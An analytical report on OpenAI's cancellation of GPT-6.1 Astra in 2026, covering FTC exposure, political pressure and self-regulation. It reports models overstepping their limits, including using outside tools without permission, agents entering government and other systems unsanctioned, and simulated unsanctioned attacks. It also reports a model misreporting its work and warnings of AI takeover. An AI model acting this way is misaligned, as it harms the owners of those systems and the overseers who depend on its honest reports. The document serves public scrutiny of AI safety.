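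GPT-6.1 Astra may be more useful to the FTC as evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which people can buy. OpenAI has publicly praised how well GPT-6 Astra keeps to its scope, and it has that model's scores on the two tests where GPT-6.1 did worse. If those scores were also poor, the FTC could ask whether OpenAI's public statements described the model fairly to customers.

Releasing GPT-6.1 without a warning would have created a more serious legal risk. OpenAI knew from its tests that the model misreported its work, so not telling users could have been a deceptive omission. The FTC was already working on a "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy", with public comments due by July 31. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) attacked that project as political control of chatbots presented as consumer protection. The FTC would not need the new policy to bring an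 ordinary case about a product's known defects.

### Using the accord as evidence

Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the promises companies made at the White House, although the accord has no penalties of its own. The FTC would do so by alleging deception, since a company that publicly promises to hire an outside auditor and never does may have misled its customers.

The FTC could sue a company for breaking the promise, but it would be difficult. The companies made the promise to the president and the general public, and the FTC would need to show that it mattered to consumers' decisions. A company that repeated the promise on the page where it sells its product would be much easier to sue. Vague wording would also protect the companies, since a promise to have "controls" is hard to break outright.

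Zweifel-Keegan also thinks Ferguson has created a de facto federal standard for record-keeping by insisting that "audit trails tell the real story", but one conference remark is weak evidence of such a standard. Still, clear records of who authorized each task and what limits they set would help a company answer a 50-page demand.

### What the FTC could win

FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, as ABC News noted according to Bot Mutiny, but the agency generally can't obtain them for a first violation of Section 5. It can if the company has broken an existing FTC order or a specific rule. One such rule requires some companies that handle health records to notify people after a breach. ChatGPT has been able to answer questions about users' medical records since July, so a leak of those records could lead to fines even for a first violation if the rule covered the service.

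Refunds are also difficult to get. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ended the agency's usual method of recovering money for consumers, which was to seek it directly in federal court. The remaining route for an ordinary Section 5 case is slower. The FTC must win before its own administrative judge and the commission, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which would rarely be true of an accidental break-in.

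The more realistic outcome is an order, which most companies accept in a settlement. It could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, keep logs and submit to outside assessments, typically for 20 years. Each violation of the order could bring a separate penalty of more than $50,000. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. The FTC has also made companies destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures.

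In principle, the FTC could try to stop a launch by asking a court for an injunction against a company that is about to break the law. It would have to show that the release was likely to be unfair or deceptive, probably within weeks and using the developer's own test results. Because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the FTC had no launch to stop.

Any FTC order about agents would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required "reasonable" data security without describing particular steps. An order telling OpenAI to contain its agents reasonably would be open to the same objection. The FTC would have to define adequate containment, which the companies' own engineers were still trying to do in the fall of 2026.

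## Did political pressure influence the cancellation?

No published evidence shows that politics led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company blamed the model's test results, as Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said on the record. Three other explanations (caution before the White House lunch, fear of liability and a lack of commercial urgency) are based on timing and circumstances. Political pressure may still have made OpenAI stricter with a model that, in Jain's words, "didn't quite meet the bar".

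### What OpenAI knew on September 28

Neither President Trump's Super Intelligence order nor the FTC's confirmation of its investigation can have caused the cancellation, because both came after the news broke. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* at 6 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, September 28. Trump signed the order on Tuesday, and the FTC confirmed its investigation on Wednesday. Jain had already given the *Journal* an interview before the story ran, so OpenAI made the decision earlier, but it hasn't said when.

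However, OpenAI could have acted in anticipation of the lunch or the order. It certainly knew about the lunch. On that Monday night, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that AI executives were about to meet Trump and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would probably attend. OpenAI could also have expected the order, because Trump had promised the new name at the UN on September 22, but a change of terminology gave it no reason to hold back a model.

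It is less clear whether OpenAI knew about the FTC investigation. The Associated Press cited a *New York Post* report that the investigation had been going on for months, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions on Wednesday. A company often learns of an FTC investigation when the agency asks it for information, and the FTC didn't formally demand any from OpenAI until mid-October. FTC staff may have contacted the company informally before then. Even if they hadn't, OpenAI's lawyers could have read public remarks by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had argued the week before that developers shouldn't escape blame for their agents.

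The bad test results may well predate the White House accord. OpenAI's training pause, which began on September 20, also covered evaluation of its most capable models. If GPT-6.1 was one of those models, its tests had probably finished by then. Mark Zuckerberg got the idea for the accord at a state dinner later that week. Political pressure could still have influenced the cancellation, since executives could have had the results for days before they decided what to do about them.

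### Pressure from both sides

Many of the loudest calls for restraint in September came from inside the industry. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, Choe (2026) described two resignations in one week. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers felt trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stopped and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they carried on.

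On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown in AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). He warned that in as little as six months, and probably within a year, an AI might be able to direct enough agents at once to seize control of the internet. He argued that even an extra year or two before models became that dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. Anthropic had started one part of his plan on its own, but the rest depended on cooperation across the industry and among governments, including authoritarian ones.

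Sam Altman also called for a slowdown. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI would wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public while it focused on safety, Choe reported.

Trump, by contrast, opposed restrictions on AI. On September 14, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social and said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he described efforts to limit the technology as a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

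*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that last remark and also describes Trump's attack on the AI executives who were urging restraint. Trump asked why they would want rules that could cripple their own companies and argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

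Voters were closer to Amodei than to Trump. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a national survey of registered voters, found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. When Quinnipiac asked which party would handle AI better, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans. Another 16% had no opinion, compared with at most 6% on each of the six other issues in the poll.

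Quinnipiac published a second set of results the next day, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

The 71% figure came out on September 29, a day after the cancellation, so it can't have influenced OpenAI, though the company would have known without it that people were worried. The figure also doesn't show how many votes AI would change, because someone can prefer a candidate's position on guardrails and still vote on the cost of living. But coming five weeks before the midterm elections, the poll gave politicians in both parties a reason to be wary of repeating Trump's line.

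### Four explanations

A restaurant that throws out its fish the night before a health inspection may have done so because of the inspector or because of the fish. It helps to ask what else the owner would have done in each case. The explanations for OpenAI's decision make different predictions too:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What connects it to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | OpenAI names specific faults and has slowed down over its own findings before | Jain's statements on the record |
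| Caution before the White House lunch | OpenAI chooses the timing or wording to suit the president | Timing |
| Fear of liability | OpenAI cuts back the work most likely to harm outsiders | Timing, and a likeness between one fault and the summer's incidents |
| Weak commercial need | OpenAI gives up the launch easily and doesn't hurry to replace the model | Timing |

### The test results

Jain told the *Journal* that two regressions made GPT-6.1 too unreliable to release safely. According to Zeff, the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. (A summary on the news aggregator One News Page, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), describes the model as acting "despite knowing it would be unsafe", a stronger claim than the *Journal*'s.) Zeff also reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during testing.

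OpenAI gave up something of value. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

OpenAI had also slowed down in August because of its own findings, before Trump's posts and Amodei's appeal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the first Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it paused more work on August 18, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. OpenAI risked releasing models more slowly than its rival while both companies were preparing to go public.

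These precedents make Jain's explanation more believable, but they don't match the cancellation exactly. OpenAI released the first Astra after a delay but dropped GPT-6.1 altogether. Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

Jain was also explaining her own employer's decision, and OpenAI published no scores that would let outsiders check her account. Someone had to judge whether the test results were bad enough to cancel the model, and "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a near miss. OpenAI might have released the same model with a warning at a calmer time. By late September, Altman had publicly asked the industry to slow down, and launching a model that did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests would have made him look insincere.

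If outside pressure affected the cancellation, it probably did so by leading OpenAI to tighten its standards. Beaumont describes the cancellation as the latest step in OpenAI's effort to slow the technology's advance, but no OpenAI executive has said publicly that the company tightened its standards because of the campaign for a slowdown.

### The White House lunch

Trump's posts gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, or at least to keep quiet about withholding it. Instead, the company confirmed that its newest model was too unsafe to sell the night before its president was due at the White House. A company trying to please Trump would more likely have waited until Wednesday. But OpenAI may not have had that choice if the *Journal* already had the story.

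A more plausible version is that OpenAI wanted to arrive with proof that AI companies can police themselves, an approach Trump praised the next day. The timing fits, but it fits OpenAI's developer conference, also on Tuesday, just as well. AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle that it was unclear whether OpenAI would announce a new version of Astra there, so the company had good reason to lower developers' hopes beforehand. Either event could explain why the news came out on Monday, but not why OpenAI cancelled the model.

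The Mexican newspaper El Imparcial, in *OpenAI frena el lanzamiento de GPT-6.1 Astra por fallas de seguridad* (2026), mentioned the upcoming meeting with Trump in its headline. Beaumont mentioned it in the second paragraph of the story. Both connected the meeting to the cancellation only by date.

A private request from officials is also conceivable, though none over GPT-6.1 has come to light. OpenAI had held back its GPT-5.6 models in June when the government asked. Trump's view that the dangers are a hoax doesn't rule out a request, since his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models that same month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI said it had chosen not to release the model, and Jain's quoted remarks don't mention the government.

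### Fear of liability

OpenAI had good reason to worry about lawsuits. Its agents had broken into other organizations' systems that summer, and one of GPT-6.1's two faults was that it tended to act without permission. On the day of the cancellation, the company issued an update on its models' access to Australian government systems, according to One News Page.

But cancelling GPT-6.1 would have been a poor way to deal with that risk, because an agent can do damage in a test whether or not the company later sells the model, as the Hugging Face breach had shown. The training pause was a much better answer. OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra on the market, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

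Liability may have mattered more for the other fault, because knowingly selling a model that misreports its work could lead to a deception claim. In that case, the test results and the legal risk would both have contributed to the cancellation.

No executive has mentioned liability as a reason for the cancellation, and no reporter has cited an inside source who did. The executives' silence is weak evidence that liability wasn't a reason, because publicly admitting that the company feared lawsuits would help the people suing it.

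### Weak commercial need

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days before the cancellation became public. Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed". Demand was so high that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, and a better model might have attracted customers it couldn't serve. Altman's decision to postpone the share sale also gave OpenAI one less reason to impress investors that autumn.

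But OpenAI planned the October launch knowing that it would follow GPT-6 Astra within two months, so the older model's age can't explain why the company changed its mind. The test results were new information and can explain the change. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation, which suggests it still saw a need for a successor.

No OpenAI executive has publicly cited weak demand for a new model as a reason for the cancellation. Commercial conditions probably made the decision less expensive but did not prompt it. Cancelling over the same test results would have cost OpenAI far more if GPT-6 Astra had been a year old and losing customers to Anthropic.

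## Did the order and the cancellation contradict each other?

The order and the cancellation did not directly contradict each other. The Super Intelligence order changed the term federal agencies use for AI and set no pace for building it, so OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without going against anything President Trump had signed. The cancellation is harder to reconcile with the administration's wider policy, which favors speed, and with Trump's dismissal of AI dangers as a hoax.

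The order and the cancellation, taken together, have at least four possible readings. The government and the industry may be moving in opposite directions, or the government may have been right to trust the industry to regulate itself. Safety may depend on decisions a company is free to reverse, which is the reading with the most evidence. Or the cancellation may have been publicity.

### Who drew the contrast

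Few writers argued that the order and the cancellation conflicted. *Donald Trump descartó poner límites al desarrollo de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, comes closest. On September 29, hours before the White House lunch, Trump launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to handle paperwork such as passport applications. He told the audience that he would never slow the growth of a technology that would surpass the Industrial Revolution.

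Infobae wrote that the president's confidence contrasted with AI companies' own warnings. It cited OpenAI's pause in training and calls for a slowdown from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This contrast between the president's attitude and the industry's is broader than one between the order and the cancellation.

RedState, a conservative American site, covered both events. Smith (2026) reported the cancellation on the morning of September 29 in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*. The article's summary said it came "as Trump prepares to put America's AI race center stage", which mentions the two stories together without claiming that they conflict. Clark (2026) covered the order that evening in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence*, which RedState billed as news of advancing American leadership in AI.

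Other outlets also put the cancellation next to something else and left readers to draw their own conclusions:

- The journalist Norman Powell discussed AI's risks, Sam Altman's statements and the White House meeting on an Argentine program, according to Perfil's *No pueden confiar en lo que está diciendo la IA* (2026).
- Democracy Now!'s *OpenAI cancela el lanzamiento de su nuevo modelo de IA* (2026), from a left-leaning American news program, followed the cancellation with Anthropic's warning to investors about "existential" risks and a $150 billion expansion of Nvidia's share buybacks. The contrast there is between companies, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the warnings of extinction.
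- An October essay, Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), carried an AFP photograph of the White House gathering. The caption noted that it came soon after OpenAI's cancellation.

Jason Blazakis, who wrote that essay, has publicly warned of the risk of extinction from AI. He argues that the renaming "isn't just about nomenclature". In his view, Trump has entered a dispute between people who expect superintelligence to bring prosperity, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, and people who fear it could kill everyone, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His argument is about the word, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 doesn't affect it.

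Conservatives also criticized the order, on other grounds. *Trump’s Push to Rename AI Becomes a Free Speech Issue* (Wright, 2026) appeared in *National Review* after Trump had targeted the Fox News host Shannon Bream. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026), a report in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, treated the cancellation as a story about a company and its tests. No prominent AI safety writer or advocate of faster development appears to have published an argument that the order and the cancellation contradict each other.

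### Policy and practice in opposite directions

The dates make it easy to argue that the two contradict each other. On Monday OpenAI said that its newest model didn't stay within its permissions or report its work reliably. On Tuesday the president inaugurated an "Era of Super Intelligence" and promised never to slow the technology down. In its technical sense, "super intelligence" means machines far beyond human ability, so the government appears to be celebrating such machines while a leading company can't get an agent to ask before acting.

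The order's provisions don't conflict with the cancellation. The order renamed AI, which Stanciuc listed alongside Trump's renaming of a gulf and a lake, but it didn't change who may release a model. Agencies could follow every instruction in the order even if OpenAI never released anything again.

The administration's other statements support it better. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* web page credits Trump with "accelerating innovation in super intelligence" and with cutting "red tape that stifles growth". The White House also presented the order as part of a strategy to speed up the use of advanced systems in science, medicine, energy and industry, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Trump ordena que su Gobierno use el término 'superinteligencia'* (2026).

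Still, a policy of speed doesn't oblige every company to hurry, so OpenAI didn't defy the order by cancelling GPT-6.1. But the model's test results give officials some reason to re-examine the belief behind the policy, that AI needs few restraints.

Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. Someone could accept OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 and still agree with him, because a model that misreports its work is a long way from that. The cancellation is stronger evidence against his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, because the guardrail that stopped GPT-6.1 was a pair of tests inside OpenAI.

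The administration had also not always favored speed. In June, under pressure from Trump to postpone the launch, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to just 20 government-approved partners, according to El Financiero's *¿Por qué Trump ‘restringió’ la nueva versión de Chat GPT 5?* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led the company to switch off two models. Trump had therefore slowed two leading companies' products that summer before saying in September that he would never slow AI's growth.

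Officials could reconcile the two by saying that they step in over national security and otherwise leave companies alone. That policy would be coherent, but it would make an exception to "never." By October, the president's supporters could see the tension too. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026), published on RedState, described the new group's task as reining in AI without "kneecapping" the American advantage.

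The real inconsistency, then, was mostly within the government's own policy. OpenAI's decision drew attention to it but did not create it.

### Self-regulation at work

After the lunch, Trump described his policy differently. He said the industry should set its own rules and the government would act against abuses, according to Perfil's *Trump defendió la autorregulación de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). If that is the policy, OpenAI had just followed it by testing its model, hearing concerns from its own researchers, and giving up a more capable product without anyone ordering it to.

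Some coverage was similarly approving. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called the decision "a sensible pause", though it found the move unusual for OpenAI. The Spanish magazine Revista Inversión ran a Bloomberg Businessweek article under the headline *OpenAI pone límites a su propia carrera* ("OpenAI sets limits on its own race", 2026).

Advocates of light regulation could also use the case. When Trump signed the June order on frontier models, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it for rejecting licensing. He argued in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that innovation, "not precautionary regulation", had made America the leader in AI. Three months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as a precaution, without any regulator requiring it.

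We can learn little from one successful cancellation about how often self-regulation works. We would also need to know how many models companies released when they should have cancelled them, and nobody outside the companies can count those.

The summer's incidents suggest that OpenAI's controls missed a lot. Democracy Now! reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites run by the Department of Education, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company's knowledge. The Commerce Department houses the office that tests frontier models for the government, so self-regulation failed to protect even an agency responsible for AI.

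Cancelling GPT-6.1 was also a fairly easy test of a company's restraint, because OpenAI was under little commercial pressure to replace a model less than a month old.

OpenAI's next steps partly support this reading. The reviews it announced in November make it less likely that stopping a bad model will depend on one executive's judgement, and a company serious about policing itself would introduce them. But without scores for GPT-6.1, customers couldn't tell how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on it. Self-regulation may have worked in both cases, but outsiders can't verify that it did in either.

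### A choice OpenAI could reverse

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, welcomed the cancellation on September 29 but wrote on Bluesky that without mandatory standards for safety and testing, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He added that he had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, and was still waiting for answers to key questions. lamplighter (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, reposted the comment on the discussion site Drudge Retort.

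The Blaze, a conservative outlet, had made much the same point in June. *After fierce debate Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* described Anthropic and OpenAI as socially responsible for limiting access to their riskiest models. One example was GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI offered only to researchers. But the article added that "there's no mandate to enforce these restrictions".

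A voluntary hold can be short. OpenAI released the first Astra model 27 days after telling Axios that the model might have "critical" hacking abilities, and by then the company had concluded that it did. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* adds in its headline that the company "releases it anyway".

That headline is a little unfair, since OpenAI at first limited the release to vetted participants in a program called Daybreak. A company that holds a model back hears from frustrated customers within days, while the people its caution protects may never know about it. In this case, users complained about the staggered rollout, and Altman apologized and promised broader access soon, TechRadar reported.

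OpenAI can fairly say that the September launch was consistent with its position in August, when, as Axios reported, it said it would eventually release the model. It has also kept to its decision about GPT-6.1, since it released a different model, GPT-6.2. Even if GPT-6.2 turns out to be a repaired GPT-6.1, safety tests are meant to find faults so that developers can fix them before release.

A broader reply is that governments also reverse themselves. Trump revoked President Biden's reporting rule, and the Commerce Department soon eased its restriction on Anthropic. Executive action can be as temporary as a company's promise. A law is harder to undo because repealing it takes another vote of Congress, while a company can change its release standard in a meeting.

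The June order ruled out compulsory approval of new models, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the order also built the "scaffolding" for it, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That benchmark covers only hacking. Mandatory standards would need another for honest reporting and scope authorization, and Van Hollen's post doesn't specify what that one should contain.

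These replies show that a law might have protected people badly, but not that anything other than OpenAI's own judgement kept GPT-6.1 off the market. This reading holds even if everyone involved acted in good faith, because the next decision may fall to different executives or to a rival with lower standards.

### Publicity

When a company publicly rejects one of its models, the others look carefully chosen. OpenAI already used safety as a selling point, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented that model as the most intelligent and aligned in the world. Refusing to sell a successor that fell short of it also reflected well on the model already on sale.

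Skeptics had raised similar suspicions about other announcements that month. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. The Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model*, called such talk "a major marketing strategy" to attract investment. The day before the cancellation became public, La Nación's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos* (2026) said that calls to regulate AI also exposed political and economic interests ahead of expected stock listings. Neither piece was about GPT-6.1, but a reader could easily extend their doubts to it.

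Critics had also accused OpenAI of hype when it withheld an earlier model. In February 2019 the company declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it to produce convincing fake text. It released the full model that November.

The comparison with GPT-2 weakens the case that publicity motivated the 2026 cancellation. Withholding GPT-2 implied that the model was too good, which is flattering. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 overstepped its permissions and misdescribed its own work, the faults most likely to put off a business considering handing its work to an agent. The news also came out the day before OpenAI's conference for developers who build products on its models. Altman had already put off selling shares to the public until 2027, so there was no imminent sale to promote.

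Publicity is a more natural explanation for the order. The Spanish news agency EFE reported in Público's *Trump ordena que su Gobierno use el término "superinteligencia"* (2026) that the new name was meant to improve AI's image as criticism of the industry grew. A new name can do that even if the technology stays the same.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited only about two to six weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. That delay would be a small sacrifice for a reputation for caution. But to count on this, OpenAI would have had to know in September that a replacement would be ready so soon and would pass the tests that GPT-6.1 had not passed, at a time when it had stopped training its most advanced models and had not said when it would start again.
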